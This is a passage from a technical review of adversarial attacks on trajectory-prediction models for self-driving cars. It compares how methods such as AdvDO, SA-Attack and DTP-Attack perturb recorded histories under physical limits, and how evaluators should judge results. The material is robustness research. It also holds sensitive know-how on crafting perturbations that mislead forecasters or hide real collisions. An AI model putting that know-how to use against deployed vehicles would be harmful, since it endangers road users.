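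Cao and colleagues object that dataset statistics are too coarse to produce realistic trajectories. Their example is that the highest acceleration in nuScenes exceeds 20 m/s², twice what a top sports car can reach. *Physically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2021) appears to contradict them, reporting that no recorded trajectory in its nuScenes data breaks its limits of −12 and +8 m/s² along the path and 10 m/s² across it.

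Differences in how the data was prepared could explain the disagreement. According to *Diverse and Admissible Trajectory Forecasting through Multimodal Context Understanding* (2020), trajectories extracted from nuScenes contain noise and missing points because of annotation errors and objects hiding one another. Suppose a car moves at a steady 10 m/s, one of its positions is missing, and the software treats the positions on either side as half a second apart. The computed speed jumps to 20 m/s and back, which gives accelerations of +20 and −20 m/s².

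Zhang and colleagues based the search attack's acceleration limit on nuScenes on three standard deviations rather than the maximum. Their limit was 2.55 m/s², so the 20 m/s² figure does not show that the attack's limits were too loose. Outliers raise such a limit by inflating the standard deviation. Suppose 99% of the accelerations in a dataset have a standard deviation of 0.6 m/s². Those values alone would give a limit of about 1.8 m/s². If tracking errors turn the remaining 1% into values of ±20 m/s², the standard deviation rises to 2.1 m/s² and the limit to 6.3 m/s².

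Errors on this scale are common in some datasets. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that 22.81% of trajectories in Argoverse 1 deviate from the nominal sampling rate, and that some trajectories labelled as five seconds long last up to 25.64 seconds. Calculating accelerations from the labelled duration would overstate them by a factor of about 26 in the longest trajectories. A smoothing filter also flagged outliers in 6.81% of the vehicle trajectories in Argoverse 1, compared with 0.86% in Argoverse 2. Even in the cleaner Argoverse 2, *TPK* (2025) found recorded trajectories that no vehicle could follow.

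The assumption of a normal distribution fails even without errors. Cars spend most of their time at nearly constant speed and occasionally brake hard, so accelerations cluster around zero with long tails. For an arbitrary distribution, up to one value in nine can lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. The limits are also symmetric around the mean, although cars brake harder than they speed up.

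Some unaltered histories will therefore exceed the limits, so even θ = 0 fails for them. A nuScenes history with three real positions on either side yields 39 values for the five quantities. If each value independently had a 0.27% chance of exceeding its limit, as under a normal distribution, about one history in ten would fail. Correlation between neighbouring values lowers that share, but long tails can raise it.

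In 2025, Schumann and colleagues ran the search attack on driving-simulator data with ten samples per second, and the altered histories were far less realistic. Their average acceleration was between 36 and 49 m/s², depending on the attack's goal. The researchers attribute this mainly to the attack using only absolute limits, with no cap on how far acceleration and curvature may move from their original values. Absolute limits also depend on the dataset, and this one included several collisions with extreme accelerations. The researchers suggest setting the limit at a quantile, such as the value that 99% of recorded accelerations stay below, and raising it only for histories that already exceed it. A few extreme values barely change a quantile, and the exception prevents histories from failing before they are altered. But the quantile still describes how people in the dataset drove, so it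 is a better guide to plausibility than to what a car can physically do.

### The missing limit on curvature

The five quantities do not include curvature, and this omission matters most for slow cars. Sideways acceleration is speed squared times curvature (v²κ), so at 1 m/s the nuScenes limit of 0.94 m/s² permits a curvature of 0.94 per metre, or a turning radius of about 1.1 m, which is far tighter than an ordinary car can turn. Below about 2.2 m/s, the limit permits curvatures above 0.2 per metre, the maximum that Schumann and colleagues allow. When Cao and colleagues tested the search attack on nuScenes in 2022, between 9 and 14% of its trajectories broke the team's own curvature limit, and one turned by nearly 90 degrees within a short distance.

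Yin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SA-Attack*, argue more generally that fixed limits cannot suit both fast and slow traffic, and show a slow car for which the search attack produced a jagged path. They also report that about 10% of the search attack's trajectories exceeded 6 m/s², which they take as the usual maximum for an ordinary car. Zhang and colleagues' nuScenes limit of 2.55 m/s² would rule this out. Yin and colleagues wrote their own version of the attack and may have used other limits or computed acceleration differently, so their figure is weak evidence against the original attack. It shows, though, that papers can use the name "the search attack" for versions with quite different limits.

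### One factor for every position

Limits that are too loose make a forecaster look more fragile than it is. The shared factor θ makes it look more robust than it is, because one position that breaks a limit shrinks the whole perturbation. In the worked example, the third shift caused the excessive jerk, but θ cut all four almost in half. Reducing only the third, from 50 to 36 cm, would have satisfied every limit and left the others at 10, 30 and 10 cm, for a total of 86 cm instead of 54 cm.

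This weakness grows as the limits tighten. When Cao and colleagues gave the search attack realistic vehicle limits, including one on curvature, it raised the ADE of the forecaster AgentFormer with a map only from 1.83 m to 1.88 m. Their own attack raised it to 3.39 m, so the search had missed much more damaging perturbations. Yin and colleagues likewise found that the search tends to get stuck and sometimes fails to produce an effective attack. Low error under this attack is therefore poor evidence that a forecaster is robust.

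In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors*, Tan, Wang and Kantaros (2022) designed an attack, TA4TP, to make the forecast follow a particular false trajectory, for example one in which the attacker's car moves into the gap between two others. The attack minimises the distance between the forecast and this target, with more weight on later positions. They kept the cap of 1 m and the limits of three standard deviations, but replaced the single θ with a separate factor for each position (θ₁, θ₂ and so on) and looked for the largest sum of factors that respects the limits. They assume that the original history already meets all the limits.

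Scaling each shift by its own factor lets the attack keep the harmless shifts, but it changes the shape of the perturbation. If all four positions move forward by 30 cm, the shifts add no acceleration. Reducing only the second shift to zero adds 2.4 m/s² at that position when the history has two samples per second. Because acceleration and jerk depend on neighbouring positions, the attacker has to check the whole history again after every reduction.

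Tan and colleagues tested their attack on GRIP++ and Trajectron++, using 100 scenarios each from Apolloscape and nuScenes. The target trajectories averaged 0.9 to 2.7 m from the true future, and the forecasts under attack came within 0.03 to 0.28 m of the targets. When the team randomly moved each altered position by up to 2% of the average spacing between positions (10 cm for a car at 10 m/s), the distance from the target rose to between 0.10 and 0.51 m, so the effect did not depend on an exact set of coordinates. The attack could not achieve more aggressive targets, such as a much higher speed, unless the team relaxed the limits.

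The distances themselves should be read with caution. Tan and colleagues report errors of 0.013 to 0.45 m on unmodified histories, while Zhang and colleagues measured 1.3 to 5.5 m for the same forecasters on the same datasets. An average error of 1.3 cm over a three-second forecast is hard to believe for city traffic, so the two sets of errors are probably not on the same scale.

### Closeness as the only safeguard

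DTP-Attack, from March 2026, relies on closeness to the original history instead of physical limits during its search. The search moves back towards the original by alternating direct steps with random ones that keep the distance roughly constant and help it escape dead ends. Li and colleagues argue against fixed limits partly because motorways and junctions need different ones.

At two positions per second, shifting a single position by 0.45 m, the largest shift they report, adds only 3.6 m/s² of acceleration. If neighbouring positions move by that much in opposite directions, the acceleration changes by 7.2 m/s², about the same as the deceleration in emergency braking.

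But 0.45 m is an average, so individual positions may have moved further. Li and colleagues label their figures, which run from 0.12 to 0.45 m, as mean squared errors. A mean squared error has units of square metres, so if the label is right, the typical shift is the square root of each figure, or between 0.35 and 0.67 m. Alternating shifts of 0.67 m add 10.7 m/s² of acceleration, which is more than tyres can supply on a dry road.

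Minimising the distance also does not favour smooth motion. Moving all four positions forward by 30 cm gives a total squared shift of 0.36 m² and adds no acceleration between them. Moving one position by 50 cm adds 4 m/s² of acceleration but gives a total of only 0.25 m², so the attack would select it if both changes fooled the forecaster. The distance reached also depends on how long the search runs. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the reported distance was 9.48 m at the start, 1.20 m after 24 queries and 0.29 m after 2,007.

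Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the forecaster and, after the search, met explicit physical limits in a check with the vehicle model from *SA-Attack*. The success rates of 41 to 81% do not show whether closeness alone would have been enough to meet those limits, because the failures include both attacks that did not fool the forecaster and attacks that failed the check. The paper also reports no accelerations for the altered histories.

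DTP-Attack's error figures are also not directly comparable with those of the search attack, because it looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error the attacker has chosen, rather than the largest error within given limits. With a threshold of 2 m for sideways deviation, the average deviations were between 2.01 and 2.33 m, so they mostly reflect the threshold. The size of the perturbation is more informative. On nuScenes, the reported perturbation needed to cause the chosen error in Trajectron++ was 0.12 m without a map and 0.45 m with one.

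An evaluator can still use an unrestricted search of this kind and check afterwards whether each altered history is physically feasible. The evaluator should then report the share of histories that pass this check separately from the share that fool the forecaster, and give the largest shift, acceleration and curvature as well as the averages.

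## Perturbing acceleration and steering through a vehicle model

An attack that perturbs positions directly must then check whether a car could have driven between them. An attack can instead perturb the control inputs and compute the positions from them with a vehicle model. *AdvSim* did this in 2021 to find traffic scenes in which a self-driving system fails. A year later, Cao and colleagues applied the idea in *AdvDO* to the past trajectories that forecasters take as input.

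### From positions to control inputs

An attack on the control inputs runs as follows:

1. Apply the inverse bicycle model to the history to get the acceleration and curvature at each step.
2. Add a perturbation to these inputs, starting from zero.
3. Run the model forwards from the original starting state to get the altered positions.
4. Run the forecaster on those positions and compute the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to the perturbation.
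5. Adjust the perturbation, move any input that is out of range to the nearest permitted value, and return to step 3.

Step 4 works because the equations of the bicycle model are differentiable. If L is the objective, p(t) the position at sample t and δ(s) the change to an input at step s, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂δ(s) = Σ ∂L/∂p(t) · ∂p(t)/∂δ(s), summed over all t > s

The sum covers every later position because a change of speed or direction affects them all. An extra 1 m/s² for a tenth of a second puts the car about 10 cm further ahead after one second and 20 cm after two. *KING* (2022) computes gradients through a bicycle model in the same way, but changes the future motion of other vehicles so that they collide with the self-driving car. *AdvSim* treats the driving system as a black box. Its most efficient search method tried 75 candidate manoeuvres per scene.

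Every path from step 3 obeys the vehicle model by construction, but that alone does not make it physically feasible. The inverse model can extract inputs from almost any sequence of positions, and the forward model will then reproduce that sequence. The 20 cm shift in the earlier example becomes a braking input of 40 m/s². The limits on the inputs exclude such impossible motion.

The change of variable makes those limits easy to enforce. An acceleration limit on positions applies jointly to three neighbouring points, and finding the nearest permitted perturbation is itself an optimisation problem. When the attack perturbs the inputs instead, the same limit is a range for one number. If the limit is 2 m/s² and the optimiser produces 2.6 m/s², the attack clips that value to 2 m/s² and leaves the other inputs unchanged, whereas the search attack would shrink the whole perturbation.

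Clipping also explains why Cao and colleagues found no violations of the curvature limit in AdvDO's trajectories. The attack enforces that limit, so the result is not independent evidence of realism. Checking a quantity that the attack does not restrict, such as sideways acceleration or steering rate, would be more informative.

### AdvDO's objective

AdvDO takes its starting inputs from the dense reconstruction of the history and combines four terms:

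L = l_obj + α · l_col + β · l_bh + γ · l_dyn

The first term, l_obj, measures forecast error as the ADE between the forecast and the recorded future. Cao and colleagues print it with a plus sign, like the three penalties. Minimising L in that form would improve the forecast, so an implementer has to give l_obj a minus sign.

The collision term, l_col, discourages paths that run into other road users. It is the average of 1/(d + 1) over all of them, where d is the distance to each one in metres. The value for a single road user is 1 at zero distance, 0.2 at 4 m and 0.05 at 19 m.

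The closeness term, l_bh, keeps the altered path near the original. If r is the distance between the two divided by a tolerance of 1 m, then

l_bh = r − σ(r) + 0.5, with σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−r))

The function that Cao and colleagues call soft clipping is nearly a straight line, with a slope between 0.75 and 1 everywhere, although its name suggests a penalty that stays small up to the tolerance and then rises steeply. The penalty is 0.77 at 1 m and 1.62 at 2 m. With their weight of β = 0.1, the second metre adds only 0.085 to the weighted penalty, so it improves the attack's objective whenever it raises the ADE by more than 8.5 cm. AdvDO therefore does not guarantee that the attacker's car stays in its lane.

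The dynamics term, l_dyn, applies the same function to heading, speed, acceleration and curvature, after rescaling each so that its lower limit is 0 and its upper limit is 1. Below the lower limit, the function becomes increasingly negative. For an acceleration range of −2 to 2 m/s², the printed formula gives 0.77 at +2, 0 at −2 and −0.77 at −6, so braking at 6 m/s² would improve the attacker's score. The team's code may differ from the formula, and the attack's hard limits on acceleration and curvature prevent the worst violations, but speed and heading have only this penalty. A reimplementation of AdvDO would do better with a penalty that is zero inside the range and grows on both sides of it.

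Corrupting a single forecast may change little, because the planner soon receives a new one. AdvDO can therefore also alter a longer path and sum the objective over several consecutive forecasts. Cao and colleagues did this for six forecasts in 150 nuScenes scenes, with a victim car that replanned every half second. The victim collided in 12 scenes when it used a rule-based planner, and in 7 when it used a planner that repeatedly optimises its motion over a short horizon. The other road users replayed their recorded motion and could not react, so a victim that braked for no reason could be hit by a following car whose driver would have braked in real traffic.

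### Fixing the first state or the current one

The vehicle model computes the other states from one known state, and Cao and colleagues tested two choices for that state. Opt-init keeps the position, heading and speed at the start of the history fixed, so the shift can grow towards the present. Opt-end keeps the present state fixed, so only the earlier part of the history changes.

Suppose a car drives at a steady 10 m/s and the history lasts 1.5 seconds. Under Opt-init, an extra 0.89 m/s² of acceleration throughout the history puts the car 1 m further ahead at the present moment and makes it 1.33 m/s faster. A forecaster that extends the current speed would then place the car 9 m ahead of its recorded position after six seconds. Under Opt-end, the present position and speed are unchanged, so the same forecaster would return its original forecast, and the attack can mislead only forecasters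 that use older positions.

The 2022 results fit this. AgentFormer with a map had an ADE of 3.39 m under Opt-init and 2.23 m under Opt-end. Not all of the difference comes from the forecaster, since a car that really is faster may well travel further than the recorded one did.

Opt-end cannot attack consecutive forecasts, because each forecast has a new present state. If all of these states had to stay as recorded, the attacker could change almost nothing.

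### Which limits always hold

Clipping works only for the inputs, because each position depends on all the inputs before it. AdvDO therefore limits positions with a penalty, while Schumann and colleagues enforce a 0.9 m limit more strictly, using the logarithmic barrier described earlier. A long step could jump over the barrier, so they halve the step size until every position stays inside the limit, then return to the normal step size in the next round.

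| Quantity | AdvDO (2022) | Schumann and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration and curvature | hard limit, plus penalty | hard limit |
| Speed and heading | penalty | no limit |
| Distance from the original path | penalty | hard limit, by barrier and step halving |
| Distance from other road users | penalty | no limit |
| Rate of change of acceleration and curvature | no limit | no limit |

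*AdvSim* rules out collisions completely. It samples about 200,000 random trajectories for a vehicle and discards those that leave the road, hit another road user or would collide with the self-driving car on its recorded path. It then replaces each trajectory the search proposes with the nearest remaining one. This takes more computation than a penalty but has no weight to tune. With a penalty, the evaluator has to check every finished trajectory, because a large enough increase in forecast error can outweigh any finite penalty.

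### Absolute and relative limits

An absolute limit applies to the altered input itself, and a relative limit applies to how far it may move from the original. Schumann and colleagues use both. With a and κ for the original acceleration and curvature at a given step, the perturbations must satisfy

max(−2, a_min − a) ≤ δa ≤ min(2, a_max − a)  
max(−0.05, −0.2 − κ) ≤ δκ ≤ min(0.05, 0.2 − κ)

Here a_min and a_max are the lowest and highest accelerations in the dataset. The relative limits keep the attack from turning gentle cruising into emergency braking, and the absolute limits keep it from adding 2 m/s² of braking to a car that is already at the edge of its grip.

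For curvature, the two can conflict:

| Original curvature (per metre) | Permitted by the relative limit | Permitted by both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| 0.18 | 0.13 to 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.20 |
| 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.27 | 0.17 to 0.20 |
| 0.26 | 0.21 to 0.31 | nothing |

In the third row, the unaltered history already exceeds the absolute limit, so the attack has to straighten the turn first. In the last row, no perturbation is allowed. Such values occur when the steering is at full lock or when tracking errors distort the path of a barely moving car. The simplest remedy is to widen the absolute limit to the original value wherever that value exceeds it.

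The figures 2 and 0.05 have changed meaning between papers. *AdvSim* set an absolute limit of ±2 m/s² on acceleration and used 0.05 to limit how fast curvature changes, in 1/m per unit of time. Schumann and colleagues, who credit AdvDO, use both numbers as relative limits. If *AdvSim*'s unit of time is the second, its limit allows curvature to change by up to 0.005 per metre between samples taken ten times a second. The later version allows a change of up to 0.1 per metre, twenty times as much. An evaluator who copies the standard limits from a paper therefore needs to check what each number restricts.

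A relative limit also does not reflect what a car can do. A cruising driver can suddenly brake at 8 m/s², but a relative limit of 2 m/s² excludes this. The limit keeps the altered history similar to the original, which helps preserve the manoeuvre, but it misses failures that occur only when the driver reacts more strongly. Results under relative limits are better described as robustness to small changes in driving than to everything a car could do.

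### How the limits interact

Which limit matters most depends on speed and on how long a change lasts. If the curvature of a straight path changes by δκ and stays there for t seconds, the car moves sideways by about

½ · v² · δκ · t²

At 10 m/s, changing the curvature by the full 0.05 per metre for one second moves the vehicle about 2.5 m. It passes the 0.9 m position limit after only 0.6 seconds, so the position limit binds first. To stay within 0.9 m for the whole second, the change in curvature must be below 0.018 per metre. At 30 m/s, it must be below 0.002 per metre, a twenty-fifth of the curvature limit. The curvature limit binds first only below 6 m/s.

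The position limit therefore also limits any sustained change in acceleration. If the perturbed trajectory must stay within a distance d of the original for t seconds, a constant extra acceleration can be at most 2d/t² in any direction, whatever the speed. With d = 0.9 m, the maximum is 1.8 m/s² over one second and 7.2 m/s² over half a second.

The position limit barely constrains brief changes in steering or acceleration that cancel each other. At 10 m/s and ten samples per second, curvature that flips between +0.05 and −0.05 per metre can move the car as little as 2.5 cm, yet it requires steering far faster than the rate given earlier. Acceleration that flips between +2 and −2 m/s² moves the car about as little and has a jerk of 40 m/s³, roughly ten times what the search attack allowed on nuScenes. That older attack was stricter in this one respect, since neither AdvDO nor its 2025 successor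 limits jerk.

Evaluators can fix this by perturbing the rate of change of curvature, as *AdvSim* does, so that clipping can also enforce the steering-rate limit. The grip limit depends on speed, so one solution is to run the model forward one step at a time and clip the curvature at each step to the smaller of the steering limit and the available sideways acceleration divided by v². The attack then obeys both limits without a penalty to tune.

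In the 2025 experiments, when Schumann and colleagues attacked the ADE without restricting the future, the largest shift in each history averaged 0.84 m, close to the 0.9 m limit. The mean acceleration rose from 0.51 to 1.66 m/s², while the mean curvature stayed at 0.006 per metre, so the attack apparently worked by changing speed far more than by steering. The position limit also constrained the changes in speed, since an extra 2 m/s² held over the whole history would have moved the car 1.3 m, which exceeds the limit.

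The optimiser's settings could also favour one input over the other. With relative limits of ±2 m/s² on acceleration and ±0.05 per metre on curvature, the same numerical step covers a forty times larger share of the curvature range. *AdvSim* removes this mismatch by rescaling its inputs so that every limit equals 1. Without rescaling, a forecaster may look robust to steering only because the optimiser searched the curvature range poorly.

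### Finding the attack first and a drivable path second

Yin and colleagues object that AdvDO's path drifts away from the original, which leaves an abrupt transition where the altered history meets the recorded future. The objection applies to Opt-init but not to Opt-end. Their own method from April 2024, SA-Attack, first looks for a damaging shape and then has a simulated car drive something close to it:

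1. Generate 20 random perturbations of the positions and improve them with PGD, with no limit except that no position may move more than 1 m.
2. Join the best result to the recorded position before the history, if there is one, and to the first recorded position after it. This gives a reference path, which need not be drivable.
3. Let a simulated car follow the reference path by pure pursuit, a steering rule that always aims at a point a set distance ahead.
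4. Sample the driven path to obtain the altered history.

If the target point lies a distance ℓ ahead and ϑ to the side of the car's current direction, the rule sets the curvature κ to 2ϑ/ℓ². Yin and colleagues set ℓ to the distance covered in two seconds at the average speed. The sideways acceleration v²κ then equals ϑ/2 at any speed, so a target 1 m to the side gives 0.5 m/s². The simulated car moves in arcs 20 cm long, along which curvature changes steadily. A vehicle model limits how quickly the curvature can change, which gives SA-Attack the steering-rate limit that AdvDO lacks.

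Yin and colleagues tested the attack on GRIP++ and Trajectron++ with 100 scenes each from nuScenes and Apolloscape. Averaged over all combinations, ADE rose by 120% and FDE by 82%. For Trajectron++ on nuScenes, ADE rose from 3.84 to 7.31 m without a map and from 1.99 to 5.34 m with one. The acceleration required by the altered histories never exceeded 1.8 m/s².

The sampling may partly explain that low figure. The arcs all have the same length, and Yin and colleagues sample them at equal intervals, which implies a constant speed. A car that had braked from 10 to 5 m/s would appear to have driven at a steady 7.5 m/s. A forecaster could hardly anticipate a stop from that history, even if the optimiser had changed nothing. Running the reconstruction on the unaltered history would show how much of the error comes from this step alone.

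Because the simulated car steers with a two-second view ahead and the reference path on nuScenes lasts at most 2.5 seconds, the car steers mostly by the path's final stretch and probably smooths away much of the shape that PGD found. PGD also doesn't account for the driven path, whereas AdvDO optimises the path that the forecaster will receive. SA-Attack outperformed Yin and colleagues' version of the search attack, but if a forecaster's error is low under SA-Attack, the reconstruction may have removed the perturbation's effect.

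*Adversarial Attack on Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Fan, Wang and Li, 2024) also ends by fitting a drivable path, but takes the initial path from a generative network. A generator proposes altered trajectories, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real driving. Training the two against each other pushes the generator towards trajectories that statistically resemble real traffic. A final optimisation adjusts the control inputs of a bicycle model until its path matches the generated one as closely as possible. On three public datasets, the attack outperformed an earlier state-of-the-art method. The discriminator addresses plausibility, and the vehicle model addresses feasibility. The final fit can weaken the attack here too, so the prediction error needs to be measured on the fitted path.

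*Safe Driving Adversarial Trajectory Can Mislead* (2024) builds smoothness into the objective instead. It uses Lagrangian relaxation, which replaces a limit with a weighted penalty for exceeding it, and describes motion in Frenet coordinates, which measure distance along and across a reference path. According to Schumann and colleagues, the objective also penalises curvature and its rate of change, which discourages the rapid alternation between left and right that AdvDO leaves unpenalised. The attack succeeded in over 87% of cases across two forecasters and two datasets, and it made a self-driving car brake hard in a production-grade simulator. However, the penalties are not hard limits, so the optimisation can still produce a sharp turn if that strengthens the attack enough.

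In *EL-Attack* (2025), Bai, Tian and colleagues replaced the vehicle model with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress a trajectory into a few numbers and reconstruct it. They perturb the compressed numbers, which represent features such as spacing and the intention to turn, and rely on the network to return realistic motion. They report success rates of 89.2% against the forecaster VectorNet and 87.6% against TNT, compared with 85.2% and 72.4% for SA-Attack, and no physical violations for either attack.

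In Bai and colleagues' comparison with older attacks, three of the four pairs of ADE and FDE values for two versions of the search attack are identical, to the centimetre, to pairs that Cao and colleagues published in 2022. Cao and colleagues' figures were for AgentFormer and Trajectron++ on nuScenes, whereas Bai and colleagues tested VectorNet and TNT on Argoverse. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so these baseline errors are not a sound basis for ranking the attacks.

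### What the vehicle model leaves out

The kinematic bicycle model describes geometry but not forces, so without the separate grip limit, a path can satisfy the model at speeds and curvatures that would make a real car slide off the road.

The model also assumes that acceleration and curvature change instantly, but real engines, brakes and steering respond with a delay. Suppose a car's acceleration approaches the commanded value with a time constant of 0.3 seconds, so it covers about 63% of the difference in that time. If the command flips between +2 and −2 m/s² every tenth of a second, the car's acceleration only swings between about +0.33 and −0.33 m/s². A trajectory with the full ±2 m/s² swing passes every limit in AdvDO, but this car could not drive it. The problem is smaller at two samples per second, because each input has half a second to take effect.

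An attack that applies the same limits to all vehicles will be wrong for some. A bus with a 6 m wheelbase and front wheels that turn 35° can reach a curvature of only 0.12 per metre, but AdvDO and its successors permit 0.2. Most datasets label cars, lorries and buses separately, so an evaluator can at least set limits by class or restrict the test to cars. The tyres, load and road surface are still unknown for a recorded history. Repeating the attack with a lower friction coefficient, such as 0.5 for a wet road, shows whether a failure depends on good grip.

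## Keeping the attacker's future consistent with its altered past

The limits described so far apply to the altered history, but a forecast's error also depends on the future it is scored against. Most attacks take that future unchanged from the recording, although the car may be unable to drive it after the altered history. Schumann and colleagues raised this objection in 2025 and proposed a remedy.

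### The left turn and the reachable set

In their example, an attacker means to turn left across the victim car's path while appearing to go straight on. Suppose the attacker's car approaches at 7 m/s and is about to turn on a radius of 12 m, which takes 4.1 m/s² of sideways acceleration. An attack on positions moves the last one forward by 0.9 m, so at ten samples per second the last step implies a speed of 16 m/s. At that speed, the tightest turn that tyres allow on a dry road has a radius of about 26 m. To slow down enough for the 12 m turn, the car would need half a second and 7 m of full braking, and by then it would have missed the turn. It goes straight on, as forecast, but the evaluator compares the forecast with the recorded left turn and reports a large error.

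A car's reachable set contains every position it can reach within a given time, given its current state and physical limits. If the tyres allow an acceleration A in any direction, then after time t the car can be at most ½At² from where it would have been had it kept its speed and direction. On a dry road, that is about 5 m after one second and 20 m after two. At low speeds, the steering limit shrinks the set further.

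Small changes to the past mostly affect the first moments of the future. In an earlier example, the attack left a car 1 m ahead of its recorded position and 1.33 m/s faster. Without braking, its lead would grow to 1.67 m after half a second, and full braking could reduce that by only 1.2 m. The car therefore cannot reach its next recorded position in nuScenes. But by braking at 8 m/s² and then accelerating at 3 m/s², it could return to its recorded position and speed after about 1.2 seconds. A rule requiring every recorded position to stay reachable would reject this attack and most others that change the present state, so a useful rule needs some tolerance.

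The triangle inequality shows how much tolerance costs. With Ŷ for the forecast, Y for the recorded future and Ỹ for the one the altered car drives:

ADE(Ŷ, Y) ≤ ADE(Ŷ, Ỹ) + ADE(Ỹ, Y)

The left side is the reported error, and the first term on the right is the true error. If the evaluator can show a drivable future that stays within 0.5 m of the recorded position at each moment, then at most 0.5 m of the reported ADE comes from scoring against the wrong future.

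### Earlier safeguards

Cao and colleagues warned in 2022 that when an attack changes a history a lot, the forecast may change because the history now means something different, not because the forecaster is weak. Their Opt-end variant avoids this problem by leaving the car's present state unchanged, so the car can still drive the recorded future. Across AgentFormer and Trajectron++, with and without maps, Opt-end raised the ADE by 15 to 32%, compared with 70 to 85% for Opt-init. Forecasters also rely heavily on the latest state, so scoring error doesn't explain the whole gap.

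The search attack also has a partial safeguard, because Zhang and colleagues apply their limits to three recorded positions after the altered stretch. A history that passes can therefore join the recorded future within the limits on speed, acceleration and jerk, but there is no limit on curvature. Schumann and colleagues overlook this safeguard when they describe the attack as limiting only the past. Yin and colleagues steer the altered path towards the first recorded future position, which is stricter than necessary if the car could rejoin its path a second later.

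Even if a car could still reach its recorded future from the altered history, that future may not be the likely one. In DTP-Attack, Li and colleagues still score forecasts against the recorded future, and one of their thresholds for success is an average sideways deviation of 2 m. Suppose a car in nuScenes drives straight at 10 m/s and the attack moves its last position 0.45 m to the left. The last step now implies a sideways speed of 0.9 m/s. A forecast that continues this motion for six seconds deviates by 3.4 m on average, which is well over the threshold even though no learned model is involved. The car could easily steer back, but it could just as well be changing lanes. It is therefore useful to run a constant-velocity forecast on the same altered history. If that forecast fails as badly as the learned one, the attack has probably made the history ambiguous without exposing a weakness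 specific to the model.

### Altering both parts of the trajectory

Schumann and colleagues' remedy is to extend the control-input attack to the whole recording. The attack perturbs the past and future inputs separately, under the same limits, and starts the altered future from the state in which the altered history ends. Each part has its own penalty for distance from the original path.

The forecaster still receives only the altered history, so when the objective is the ADE, the future inputs affect only the distance penalty. The optimiser uses these inputs to steer the car back towards its original path. Changes to the history that make this return harder increase the penalty, so the optimiser tends to avoid them.

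In the published formula, the ADE still compares the forecast with the recorded future. The altered future shows only that the car could have stayed near its original path. Since the attack has already computed that future, an evaluator can also score the forecast against it with almost no extra computation. If the two scores differ greatly, the measured error depends on which future is used.

### Three ways to measure distance

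The penalty for each position is −ln(0.9 − d), the logarithmic barrier described earlier, where d is a distance in metres. With p for original and p̃ for altered positions, the two basic distances are:

time-specific: d(t) = ‖p̃(t) − p(t)‖  
trajectory-specific: d(t) = distance from p̃(t) to the nearest point on the lines joining the original positions

The combined rule, which Schumann and colleagues call time-trajectory-specific, applies the second distance to every position and also applies the first distance to the last position.

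| Rule | What the altered car may do |
|---|---|
| Time-specific | Be up to 0.9 m from its original position at each moment, in any direction |
| Trajectory-specific | Run early or late along the path, and stray up to 0.9 m from it |
| Combined | The same, but be within 0.9 m of its original position at the last moment |

A car that brakes gently and falls 2 m behind without leaving its line breaks the time-specific rule but obeys the trajectory-specific one. The combined rule allows the delay in the middle of the history if the car has nearly caught up by the time of the forecast. In a left turn across traffic, a late car may no longer have room to cross in front of the victim car. Schumann and colleagues therefore tested the time-specific and combined rules on the history. For the future they used the trajectory-specific rule, because they wanted to preserve the manoeuvre but not its exact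 timing. Since this rule lets the future run early or late, it no longer limits the scoring error to 0.9 m.

The combined rule permits everything that the time-specific rule permits, so a perfect optimiser would find an attack at least as strong under it. In the tests on control inputs, however, attacks under the combined rule were generally weaker. Schumann and colleagues attribute this to a doubled penalty on the last position, but by their printed formulas the increase is much larger. The time-specific rule averages the penalty over the 12 positions of the history, while the combined rule adds the last position's penalty at full weight, so that position counts at least twelve times as much as it does under the time-specific rule.

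The barrier also discourages perturbations far below the limit. Its slope is already 1.1 per metre at zero distance, so the optimiser rejects small shifts that do not raise the forecast error enough to offset the added penalty. Barrier methods usually reduce the barrier's weight step by step, which lets the solution approach the limit. Without that reduction, a low error under this attack is weak evidence that the forecaster withstands every perturbation of up to 0.9 m.

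### Collisions that the forecaster does not foresee

Earlier collision attacks made the victim car predict a collision that would not happen, so that it braked for no reason. Schumann and colleagues also tried the reverse, a false-negative collision, in which the attacker's car heads for a real collision while the forecast shows it passing safely. The attack minimises

min over t of ‖ỹ(t) − e(t)‖ + (1/T) · Σ ‖ŷ′(t) − ŷ(t)‖

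where ỹ is the attacker's altered future, e is the victim car's recorded position, and ŷ and ŷ′ are the mean forecasts from the original and altered histories. The first term brings the two cars together at some moment. The second keeps the forecast close to what it would have been without an attack. Only the limits on acceleration and curvature restrict the altered future, which may leave the original path altogether.

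Against Trajectron++, 72.3% of the altered paths collided with the victim car, but only 1.8% of the predicted ones did. The study gives no collision rate for the unaltered paths. It was probably low, because forecasts from unaltered histories were off by only 0.115 m on average and 1.5% of them collided. Attacks on positions reached 71 to 74%, but those figures mean little because a single future position can jump onto the victim car's path, which no real car could do. Jeroen Hagenus's 2024 thesis, an earlier version of the work by Schumann and colleagues, shows such a case.

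In the attack on control inputs, the largest shift in each history averaged only 5 to 7 cm, so the forecaster received a practically ordinary history, after which the car did something unusual. No forecaster can reliably predict which of two futures will follow when the histories before them are almost the same. An evaluator could measure how much the altered history contributes by leaving the history as recorded and optimising only the future. If the collision rate stayed near 72%, the attack would have shown only that drivers can swerve without warning after any history.

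The warning time of 1.2 seconds should also be interpreted carefully, because it equals the length of the forecast (twelve steps of 0.1 seconds) and the test could not have counted a later collision. Schumann and colleagues chose the moment of the forecast so that the victim car could barely stop before the junction. In the test, the victim car kept to its recorded path at constant speed, whereas a real one would receive new forecasts and react. If a car travelling at 15 m/s starts braking at 8 m/s² after 0.3 seconds, it will be 3.2 m further back after 1.2 seconds than if it had not braked. That could avoid some collisions and would make others less severe.

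Cao and colleagues' simulations suggest that replanning helps a car avoid collisions. Their victim car collided in 26 scenes with the rule-based planner and 10 with the optimising one when it followed a single six-second plan, compared with the 12 and 7 reported earlier for a car that kept replanning. The replanning car had fewer collisions even though the attack on it targeted several forecasts in a row.

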